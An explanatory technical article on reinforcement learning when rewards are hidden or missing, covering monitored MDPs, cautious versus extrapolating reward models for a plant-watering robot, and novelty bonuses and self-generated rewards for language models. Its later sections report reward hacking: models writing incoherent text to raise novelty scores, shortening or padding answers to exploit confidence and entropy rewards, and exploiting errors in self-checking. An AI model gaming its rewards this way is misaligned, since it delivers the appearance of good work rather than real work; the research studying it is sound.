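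## Acting when some rewards can never be observed

A household robot that never gets feedback on how it waters the plants still has to decide whether to water them. It can't learn the answer from experience, so its designer has to build in an assumption. The robot can assume the worst about every reward it will never see, which protects against disaster but misses good opportunities. Or it can assume that hidden rewards follow the same pattern as visible ones. This second approach has produced good policies in tasks that are formally unsolvable, but it has also led an agent to water cacti by mistake.

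### The minimax-optimal policy

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Alireza Kazemipour and colleagues, illustrates the cautious assumption with three actions. RIGHT leads to a snake and UP leads to gold bars. LEFT leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. The table uses the rewards from the paper's experiments: −10 for a snake, 0.1 for gold and 1 for treasure.

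| Action | Reward if LEFT hides a snake | Reward if LEFT hides treasure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| UP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| RIGHT | −10 | −10 | −10 |

UP has the best worst case, so an agent that follows the minimax-optimal policy takes the gold. In longer tasks, the definition covers whole policies. Let r_min be the lowest reward the environment can give. The minimax-optimal policy is then

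the policy π with the highest expected return when every never-observable reward equals r_min

If the agent can observe every reward, there is nothing to replace with r_min, and the minimax-optimal policy is simply the best policy.

This criterion ignores missed gains. In the two-button problem, an agent could limit its largest possible loss by pressing each button some of the time. By the same calculation, the agent here would choose LEFT 8% of the time, lowering its largest possible loss from 0.9 to 0.83 per choice. But if LEFT leads to a snake, its average reward falls from 0.1 to −0.73. The minimax-optimal policy avoids this risk by never choosing LEFT.

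### What caution gives up

If LEFT hides treasure, the cautious agent earns 0.1 instead of 1 every time and never finds out. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely the treasure is. Let g be the hidden reward if the outcome is good, w the hidden reward if it is bad, and s the reward for the safe alternative. Taking the risk pays on average if the probability q of the good outcome satisfies

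q > (s − w) / (g − w)

In the example with the snake and the treasure, the threshold is 10.1/11, or 92%. If the penalty for a snake were 1 instead of 10, the threshold would be 55%.

Kazemipour's master's thesis, also titled *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, applies the idea to a robot that meets an unfamiliar plant. The robot waters it a few times, and if it still receives no feedback, it treats the plant as a cactus and stops. The thesis describes the result as suboptimal but not catastrophic if the plant was not a cactus. It adds that the strategy is reasonable only if watering a cactus is the worst thing that can happen, but leaving a thirsty plant to die might be worse.

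The value of r_min can also affect whether the agent does anything useful. Suppose a goal worth 1 lies behind a single unmonitored cell whose true reward is 0. With γ = 0.99 and r_min = −10, the agent values the trip at −10 + 0.99 = −9.01 and stays where it is. With r_min = −0.5, it values the trip at 0.49 and goes. A designer who sets r_min too low may therefore get an agent that won't cross a harmless cell, but setting it too high loses the guarantee.

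### How Monitored MBIE-EB works

Monitored MBIE-EB, an algorithm by Kazemipour and colleagues, learns the minimax-optimal policy without being told which rewards are observable. It extends MBIE-EB, which adds β/√N to the value of each action, where N counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state. Monitored MBIE-EB replaces this single count with three, because the agent learns about the environment reward, the monitor reward and the next state at different speeds. The last column gives the number of separate counts in the 6 × 6 grid where the agent can ask to see its reward.

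| What the agent does not know | What it counts | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | times it observed the reward for this environment action | 180 |
| Monitor reward | times it took this monitor action | 2 |
| Next state | times it took this combination of actions in this state | 360 |

The penalty for asking is the same in every cell, so the agent can learn it from a few requests anywhere in the grid and doesn't have to relearn it for each of the 180 environment actions.

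The agent then plans with the total

R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N

where R̄ᵉ and R̄ᵐ are the average environment and monitor rewards it has observed, and Nᵉ, Nᵐ and N are the counts in the table. If a reward is never observable, Nᵉ stays at zero and ordinary optimism would keep drawing the agent back. For any environment action with Nᵉ = 0, the algorithm therefore replaces the first two terms with r_min.

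This creates a new problem. Before the agent has seen any rewards, it assumes the worst about all of them, so it has little reason to go and look. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In an optimise episode, the agent follows the plan above. In an observe episode, it ignores the task and maximises a different bonus, which pays for observing an environment reward for the first time:

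bonus = 1 − e^(−c/N) + β_obs/√N

The first part applies only while Nᵉ = 0, before the agent has seen the reward. It is an upper estimate of the probability that the next try will reveal the reward, given that N tries have not. The constant c sets how much evidence the agent needs before it gives up. With c = 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one failed try, 0.26 after ten and 0.05 after about 60.

In the corridor with two coins, an optimistic agent never pressed the monitoring button. In an observe episode, however, pressing it is often the best plan, because the agent is rewarded for seeing what a coin is worth. Attempts to see this with monitoring off keep failing, so their bonus shrinks and the agent switches to attempts with monitoring on.

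In the theory, all observe episodes come at the start of training. In their experiments, Kazemipour and colleagues instead let the number of observe episodes grow as the base-1.005 logarithm of the number of episodes k. By this rule, roughly the first 1,460 episodes are observe episodes, but after 10,000 episodes there have been only about 1,850 observe episodes in total. The share of training spent looking for new rewards therefore falls towards zero, but the agent never stops looking.

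### How long learning takes

Let ρ be the lowest probability with which the monitor shows a reward that it sometimes shows. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy comes within ε of the minimax-optimal return on all but about

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

steps. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of combined states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. In words, the number of poor steps grows in proportion to the size of the task and to 1/ρ, and it grows much faster as the designer demands more accuracy or gives more weight to distant rewards. Rewards that the monitor never shows do not enter into ρ, so the bound also holds for unsolvable problems.

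The factor 1/ρ comes from waiting for feedback. If the monitor shows a reward on 5% of tries, the agent needs 20 tries on average for each reward it sees. To average n rewards, it needs about n/ρ tries. No algorithm can avoid this. Kazemipour and colleagues adapt an older result about choosing among k buttons to show that any method which reliably finds a button within ε of the best must, in some cases, press at least

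(c₁k / (ρε²)) ln(c₂/δ)

times, where c₁ and c₂ are constants.

The agent also has to learn where its actions lead, which can take longer than learning the rewards. In the proof, the number of states, |S|, replaces 1/ρ in the bound when 1/ρ is smaller than |S|. With 100 states, the bound is the same for ρ = 5% as for ρ = 100%, but ten times higher for ρ = 0.1%. The bound is only an upper limit on the number of poor steps, and in practice learning can slow down well before ρ gets that low.

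### Results with hidden penalties

The main test was Bottleneck, a small grid with a treasure chest, gold bars, snakes and several cells whose reward the monitor never shows. Entering one of these cells gives a hidden reward of −10. The agent controls monitoring with a button, as in the earlier grids. While the monitor is on, it shows the other rewards every time in one version and only 5% of the time in another.

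Averaged over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB reached the return of the minimax-optimal policy in both versions, though much more slowly in the second. Directed Exploration-Exploitation, the earlier method that tries every combination of states and actions about equally often, did not. Its reward model starts with random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and the agent never observes the rewards that would correct these values for the hidden cells, so it kept entering those cells. When Kazemipour and colleagues set the initial values to −10, it could also learn to avoid the hidden cells, but it performed poorly when the monitor had many states and actions.

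They also tested the new algorithm with parts removed. Without the worst-case values, the agent visited the hidden cells endlessly. With worst-case values but no observe episodes, it succeeded when the monitor always showed the observable rewards, because a single visit was enough to learn whether a reward was observable. It failed when the monitor showed them only 5% of the time, because it gave up on rewards that it would eventually have seen.

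On 48 benchmarks from earlier research, Monitored MBIE-EB clearly outperformed Directed Exploration-Exploitation in 43 and roughly matched it in the other five. The agent can observe every reward in these benchmarks under some circumstances, so the results are evidence that it explores more efficiently, not that its caution helps. In Bottleneck, the hidden rewards really were the worst possible. So none of these tests measures how much the agent loses when a hidden reward is good.

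A designer who knows how the monitor works can save the agent some of this effort. When Kazemipour and colleagues gave the agent a model of the monitor in the 5% version of Bottleneck, it needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the minimax-optimal policy. The model specified from the start which rewards were observable and how often, so the agent did not waste tries on the rest.

The algorithm needs a table of counts, which limits it to small tasks. It also treats each hidden reward as unrelated to every other reward. If a robot gets feedback only in the left half of a room, the algorithm assigns the lowest possible reward to every action in the right half, even if the plants there are identical to those on the left.

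### Applying visible rewards to unmonitored places

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested the opposite assumption in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. Their plant-watering robot learns from a neural reward model. Each plant is fully dry, partly dry or wet, and plants dry out at random during an episode of 100 steps. Besides the penalty for overwatering, the robot loses 0.2 each time it spills water on the floor. This small environment has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many to list in a table.

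In the half-room experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room and could not request them in the right half. The problem is formally unsolvable because the robot cannot rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. Yet it learned to water the plants on both sides and earned similar rewards in each half. When the researchers treated missing rewards as zero instead, the robot ignored the plants on the right. When they skipped updates whenever the reward was hidden, it watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near the walls.

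Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure how well the reward model carries over with the ratio

average squared error where rewards are hidden / average squared error where they are visible

A ratio near 1 means that the model predicts hidden rewards as accurately as visible ones. Over ten runs of the half-room experiment, the ratio was 1.004. The set-up favours this result because the robot sees the room from its own position, so a dry plant directly beneath it looks much the same on either side of the room, and watering it earns the same reward.

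Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added four cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never saw it. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input encoded the two differently. Nothing in its training had shown that the difference mattered. They call this overgeneralisation.

The error ratio in this experiment was about 2 billion, but its size means little. If the error on hidden rewards stays at 0.2 while the error on visible ones falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio rises from 2,000 to 2 billion without any change in what the robot does. The ratio also varied enormously between runs. Calculating it requires access to the hidden rewards, so a designer can use it in experiments but not as a warning signal for a real robot in a home.

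### Caution through disagreement

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) makes a reward model more cautious where it has little evidence. The method trains many neural networks on the same visible rewards and, like the disagreement bonus, treats differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. The agent repeatedly draws N networks at random and improves its policy according to the k that give it the lowest return. Setting k = N gives ordinary averaging, and a small k with a large N comes close to assuming the worst. This procedure approximates conditional value at risk, a standard measure of risk that averages the results over the worst share of cases.

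Suppose ten networks predict the reward for watering an unfamiliar plant as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9, and leaving the plant alone earns 0.

| Rule | Predicted reward for watering | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten (10-of-10) | 0.2 | water |
| Average of the lowest five (5-of-10) | −0.3 | leave it |
| Lowest one (1-of-10) | −0.9 | leave it |

For a familiar dry plant, all ten networks would predict a reward of about 1, so the robot would water it under every rule. The worst case here is the lowest reward that any of the networks predicts, which can be much higher than r_min.

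Mohammedalamen and colleagues first tested this on images. The agent earned 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly, 0 for a mistake, and always 0.25 for asking for help. They then showed it pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct. An agent with a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. With the 1-of-20 rule and a policy computed for each picture separately, the agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of pictures of letters, but on only 2% of new digits. Asking had always earned the same reward, so the networks' estimates of its value agreed, and the agent chose it without being told it was safe.

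The effect was much weaker when the agent chose one policy for all the pictures together. The agent asked for help on only 29% of the clothing pictures, probably because a network that is pessimistic about one picture can be optimistic about another, so the most pessimistic networks overall are less extreme.

### The botanical garden

Mohammedalamen and Bowling applied the cautious method to a fourth plant-watering task. The monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, so the robot could learn the penalty for watering a cactus. The unmonitored half also contained four unfamiliar plants. The robot receives three numbers for each plant: (1, 1, 0) for an ordinary plant, (0, 1, 1) for a cactus, and one of five other codes for a new plant.

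A model might predict the reward for watering a plant by starting from −0.2, the reward for watering the bare floor, and adding a weight for each of the three numbers in the plant's code. The smallest weights that give 1 for a dry ordinary plant and −1 for a cactus are 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93. The next table compares the resulting predictions with how often the robot watered each type of plant per episode, averaged over 30 runs.

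| Plant in the unmonitored half | Prediction of the simple model | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New (1, 0, 0) | 0.87 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New (1, 1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New (0, 1, 0) | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New (1, 0, 1) | −0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New (0, 0, 1) | −1.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

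The robot with one reward model watered the plant coded 1, 0, 0 almost as often as ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest the plant looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The robot's behavior came from how the designers had coded the species, not from anything about the plant itself. The simple model makes the same kind of mistake.

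The most cautious policy watered this plant about a fifth as often as the robot with one reward model, and it still watered ordinary plants slightly more. Averaging many networks, with no aversion to risk, accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the figure from 4.01 to 1.23. Adding risk aversion lowered it further, to 0.75. The result for the single model is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02, so the real difference could be much smaller.

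Watering a new plant less often is an improvement only if water harms it. The method makes the robot act less when it is uncertain, which would have hurt a new plant that needed water. The experiment also does not show that the method would have saved the cacti in the earlier task. The robot in that task had seen no plant that water harmed, so all the networks might have predicted that a cactus needs water. When the networks all make the same wrong prediction, the method does not make the robot cautious.

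The method needs more computation than a single model, and training its 500 networks took about 83 hours on a graphics processor. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also found that longer training could make a robot with a single reward model perform worse. In a version where the robot could ask to see its rewards, its performance fell after about six million steps and it began asking again. A designer should therefore keep the best earlier version of the policy rather than assume the latest is better.

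### Agents that need rewards after training

An agent that maximises a single sum of rewards does not need to observe them once it has learned a good policy, as long as its surroundings stay the same. A designer can therefore train a robot in a laboratory full of sensors and then use it in a home without them. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that some agents with several objectives still need to observe rewards after deployment.

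Suppose a delivery robot serves two households and receives a separate reward for each. The designer wants to treat them fairly, so she scores each day by the smaller of the two totals. In the morning, the robot can make a delivery that gives 4 to one household at random and 0 to the other. In the afternoon, it can give 4 to whichever household it chooses. If it knows who benefited in the morning, it helps the other household, and both end the day with 4. If it does not know, half the time it helps the same household again, leaving one with 8 and the other with 0, so the average score is 2. The robot could instead choose a morning route that always leaves both households with 3.

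| Training | After deployment | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| With the true rewards | the robot sees the true rewards | 4 |
| With the true rewards | a reward model replaces them | 2 |
| With the reward model | the same reward model | 3 |

The robot needs to see its rewards even after it has stopped learning, because its best action in the afternoon depends on what happened in the morning. A reward model cannot fully replace them, because it predicts the average morning reward, 2 for each household, which never occurs. The robot trained on true rewards still takes the risky route and then has to guess what to do in the afternoon. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the reward model from the start if the designer knows that rewards will be missing after deployment, so that the agent learns to take the safer route.

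The problem arises only when the designer combines the objectives in a non-linear way, such as by taking the smaller total, and the agent can reach the same state with different past rewards. The problem is milder if fairness matters only on average over many days, because the agent should then track expected rewards, which a reward model can supply. When the robot needs the true rewards, a broken reward sensor can ruin a good policy even if the robot still sees everything else.

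### Choosing between caution and extrapolation

A designer should first find out whether the reward can ever be observed. If the owner is sometimes at home, the robot can try watering a new plant then, as Parisi and colleagues suggest, and does not need to assume anything about the reward.

If a reward can never be observed, extrapolating from visible rewards requires a reason to believe that the same rule determines both. The agent's input must also show any difference that affects the reward, and its training data must include examples in which that difference changed the reward. The half-room task met these conditions for ordinary plants. In the cactus task, the input showed the difference, but the training data did not reveal its effect. The reward model's accuracy on visible rewards cannot confirm that the conditions hold, because it was almost perfect in both tasks.

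To act cautiously, an agent needs a realistic value for the worst possible reward and a safe alternative. If every reward is hidden, all actions have the same worst case, so no action is more cautious than another. Doing nothing can be harmful in tasks such as watering plants or giving medicine, so it is not always a safe alternative.

When both options are available, the designer can use the threshold from the snake example to work out how confident they need to be. If watering an unfamiliar plant earns 1 when the prediction is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, and leaving it alone earns 0, the robot should water it if the prediction is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake would destroy a plant worth 9, and so lose 9 instead of 1, the prediction has to be more than 90% likely to be right. Disagreement between networks can be a sign that a prediction is unreliable, but it does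 not measure this probability, so the designer has to estimate it from knowledge of the task.

Occasional inspections can replace some of this guesswork. If the owner checks the right half of the room after one watering in 100 and gives the robot the correct reward, the robot can observe rewards there, with ρ = 0.01. It needs about 100 waterings for each reward it sees, but a few inspections would have exposed the mistake with the cacti.

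## Language models trained with bonuses or with self-generated rewards

Rewards for large language models can be sparse or missing. A model seldom finds the right answer to a hard mathematics problem, and for many other tasks nobody has a correct answer to check against. When rewards are sparse, researchers can add a novelty bonus to the reward for correct answers. This has raised average scores by about two to four points in tests on small models. When there is no correct answer to check against, researchers can reward the model for its confidence or for agreement among its answers. This often works nearly as well as checking the answers at first, but accuracy usually collapses if training continues.

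### One reward at the end of each answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete. For math problems, a program then compares the final answer with the known one and gives, for example, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

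Many developers train on this reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains a correct answer.

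The advantages are also zero when every answer is correct. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) add in *ExTra* that on easy problems GRPO tends to narrow the model to a few ways of reasoning, which reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. Researchers measure this benefit by pass@16, the share of problems that at least one of 16 answers solves. Pass@1 is the share that a single answer solves.

### Surprise as a measure of novelty

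A language model almost never writes the same long answer twice, so counting exact answers is useless. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, then hashing the embedding into a code and counting the codes. Most answers got the same few codes or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between different lines of reasoning.

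They then measured how surprising each answer was to the model that wrote it. For an answer with T tokens,

surprise = −(1/T) Σ log(probability the model gave to each token)

An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.8 has a surprise of 0.22 per token, while nonsense whose tokens each had a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9 per token, about 30 times as much. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can therefore raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text.

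Dai and colleagues limit this by capping the bonus at a fraction of the size of the checked reward:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise)

Here r is the checked reward, ω is a weight that falls during training, κ sets the cap, and α scales the surprise. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1, with ω = 1 and κ = 2. A wrong answer can then score at most −0.5, however surprising it is, so it always scores below a correct one.

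The cap does not remove the incentive completely. When all eight answers are wrong, their totals differ only because of the bonus. If seven have a total of −0.9 and a nonsensical one has −0.5, the average is −0.85 and GRPO gives the nonsensical answer an advantage of +2.65.

The bonus helped somewhat. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on four tests was 48.2% with plain GRPO and 50.6% with the bonus. The two hardest tests have 30 questions each, so the gain of 2.5 points on each was less than one question. With a constant weight ω, the average stayed at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly.

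The bonus also kept the model more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, this difference was present at first but disappeared during training. The result fits a theorem in the paper that, among wrong answers, the bonus reduces the probability of the most confident ones by the largest proportion.

Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus for disagreement among several estimates of an answer's expected reward, using a different learning algorithm, PPO. The average was 46.5% without the bonus, 48.6% with 16 estimates, and only 46.6% with two.

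### Paying only for correct answers

Hu and colleagues avoid rewarding nonsense by giving no bonus to wrong answers. Their method, ExTra, compares the embedding of each correct answer with those of other answers to the same problem:

bonus = 1 − similarity to the most similar other answer

A correct proof by a new route might have a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest neighbour and receive a bonus of 0.4, while a reworded copy with a similarity of 0.95 receives 0.05. ExTra adds this bonus to the advantage after GRPO has scaled the checked rewards, so the bonus does not affect that scaling. When all answers are correct and the ordinary advantages are zero, the model can still learn to prefer the more unusual solutions.

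A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with plain GRPO averaged 47.1% pass@1 and 66.4% pass@16 on six mathematics tests. Adding the novelty bonus alone raised these to 51.1% and 70.6%. The full method, which also reuses promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. On a second model, the full method raised pass@1 by only one point.

The next table shows the full method with different bonus weights.

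| Weight of the bonus | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The model did worse with a bonus weight of 5 than with plain GRPO, even though only correct answers could earn the bonus. When Hu and colleagues based the bonus on the model's surprise instead of the distance between answers, pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 67.9%. However, the distance is slower to calculate and added about 200 seconds to each training step.

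*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also restricts its bonus to correct answers but measures surprise with a frozen copy of the starting model, so the measure doesn't change during training. It scores each answer on its 100 most surprising tokens and compares that score with those of other correct answers to the same problem. A correct answer that is more conventional than average therefore loses some reward.

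A visit-count bonus can lead an agent through a maze to its first reward, but a bonus restricted to correct answers gives the model nothing until it has already solved the problem. It therefore widens the range of solutions without helping the model find the first one. When every answer to a problem is wrong, ExTra starts new attempts from the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty, much as Go-Explore returns to a stored place. According to Yang and colleagues, i-MENTOR gives its prediction-error bonus, modelled on Random Network Distillation, only to wrong answers. They found no study that compares these bonuses on a shared benchmark.

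### New states for agents that act

Novelty is easier to define when a language model acts in an environment that responds. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents in such tasks often repeat an action that has just failed, or walk back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. Dupty and colleagues subtracted 1/40 of the reward for success whenever the agent received an observation it had already seen in the episode, so an agent with eight repeated observations would lose a fifth of that reward.

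The agent gets no reward for new observations, so it gains nothing by seeking them out. It also can't avoid the penalty by writing strange text, because the environment produces the observations. But the method compares observations word for word, so if the text included a clock, every observation would look new and the penalty would never apply.

Dupty and colleagues trained two agents in ALFWorld, one with the penalty and one without, with otherwise identical settings, and tested them after 100 training steps. The table gives the results in rooms neither had seen.

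| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited per episode | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks, succeeding in 94% of ALFWorld tasks after 300 training steps, compared with 54% for an agent trained with ordinary PPO. The 54% figure comes from another paper, so the gap may partly reflect differences other than the penalty. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may get stuck less often even without the penalty.

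A designer can also reward a particular kind of exploration. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a textbook to consult while it wrote mathematical proofs. The model earned a bonus for using the textbook at least once, but only if its final proof was correct. Training on correctness alone could raise accuracy while the model consulted the textbook less. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5% over the whole training, which relied mostly on rewards for correct proofs, so the increase does not measure what the bonus added.

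### Confidence and agreement instead of a checked answer

In all these methods the model still receives a checked reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, removed it. Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO but replaces correctness with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from treating all tokens as equally likely. With V possible tokens,

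self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ log(V × probability of each possible token)

averaged over the positions in the answer. If there were only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51. This is nearly the reverse of CDE's bonus, since the model earns more for being sure and less for being surprised.

Another method, *TTRL* (2025), rewards agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. If five of eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, the five answers of 12 earn the reward, whether or not 12 is correct.

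Zhao and colleagues compared these signals by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems. The first two tests in the table cover mathematics, and the other two cover programming, which this training did not include.

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
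| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding answers that matched the most common one worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers, and rewarding self-certainty worked slightly worse. In programming, rewarding self-certainty worked best. *TTRL* also reports results close to those from training on the test questions with their correct answers.

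A third approach, entropy minimisation, rewards the model for low uncertainty (entropy) about the next token. Several groups reported early gains from it, but it is the easiest of these rewards to exploit.

### Decline in longer training

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five such rewards over longer training in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same 17,000 problems Dai and colleagues used. With majority voting, the model at first matched or beat the same model trained on correct answers. Its accuracy then fell, while the majority-vote reward kept rising because the model's answers to the same problem matched each other more and more often.

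When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model learned to answer too briefly, because this reward favours short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while 100 such tokens have one of 0.00003. With the two entropy rewards, the model padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

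He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of answers per problem and strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They also trained four other models with majority voting and tracked how often the vote gave the same reward as the correct answer would have.

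| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | collapsed by step 40 |
| The same model after supervised fine-tuning | improved at first, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | near zero agreement with the true reward by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | stayed above 80% throughout |

The last model did not collapse during the test, although He and colleagues call collapse inevitable. Training on only 32 or 128 problems also kept the model stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. This suggests that majority voting is safer for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for long, general training.

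### Why the vote can help and then fail

A short calculation shows what majority voting does to a single problem. Let p be the share of answers that agree with the most common one. He and colleagues show that if the model fully optimised this reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its current policy, the share would become

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, repeating this raises p from 0.6 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Actual training moves in the same direction, but more slowly. The most common answer comes to dominate whether it is right or wrong, which He and colleagues call sharpening.

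Sharpening can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time, and answers another correctly 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. After sharpening, it is always right on the first and always wrong on the second, so its average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with an entropy reward, and its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

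This calculation alone does not predict a collapse, because it assumes that the most common answer to each problem never changes. Under that assumption, accuracy would level off at the accuracy of the first vote. For agreement with the true reward to fall to almost zero, the most common answer must have changed from right to wrong on many problems. He et al. suggest that training on a large set of problems changes the model's behaviour as a whole, while training on a small set mainly changes its answers to the problems in that set.

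Such spillover can also help. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the answer with the highest internal reward was usually wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two problems it had not practised. Spillover may also explain why *TTRL* could exceed the accuracy of the majority vote it learned from.

### What pretraining had already taught

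These results suggest that training on an internal signal mainly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, when it learned to predict large amounts of text. The smaller model in the Intuitor study, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote repetitive text and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems before this training, and solved 71.1% afterwards. A confidence score contains no mathematics, so the model must already have had much of the necessary knowledge.

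A stronger test is to use a reward that does not track correctness at all, as Shao and colleagues did in 2025. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that such spurious rewards can still improve mathematical reasoning in some models, because training activates reasoning patterns from pretraining. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward contained useful information. Researchers need to compare a new internal reward with a spurious one, on more than one family of models.

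Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the model no reward in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They set every advantage to 1, so the model trained on all its own answers, good and bad. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | No reward | Checked reward | No reward, then checked reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
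| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.4% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

The Llama model more than doubled its score without any information about which answers were right. Much of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, an explanation that He and colleagues cite for the early gains from entropy rewards. The checked reward then added another 19 points. The small gains in the last column are less certain, because Xiong and colleagues report each model's best score during training, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

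The proof that unrewarded training helps also relies on pretraining. It assumes that the tokens the model comes to favour more than the original model did tend to be better ones. If the model's preferences were wrong, the same procedure would strengthen its errors.

### What this means for an unobserved reward

Internal signals can substitute for correct answers when the model already tends to be right when it is confident, but they do not give it information about a reward it cannot observe. Suppose a client prefers one of two logos, the model cannot know which, and it chooses logo A in 70% of its answers. Training on the majority vote will push this towards 100%, whichever logo the client prefers. As with the agent that cannot observe the reward for LEFT, training strengthens the model's initial belief without testing it.

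Mathematics is a favourable case because pretraining has already connected problems with correct solutions, and because an answer can be checked without anyone who already knows it. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and anyone who knows the rules can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. When He and colleagues had a model check its own Countdown solutions, it did much better than with an entropy reward, although after about 200 steps it began to exploit errors in its checking before recovering. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to keep a popular wrong answer from winning the vote. In both cases the check adds information that the vote lacks.

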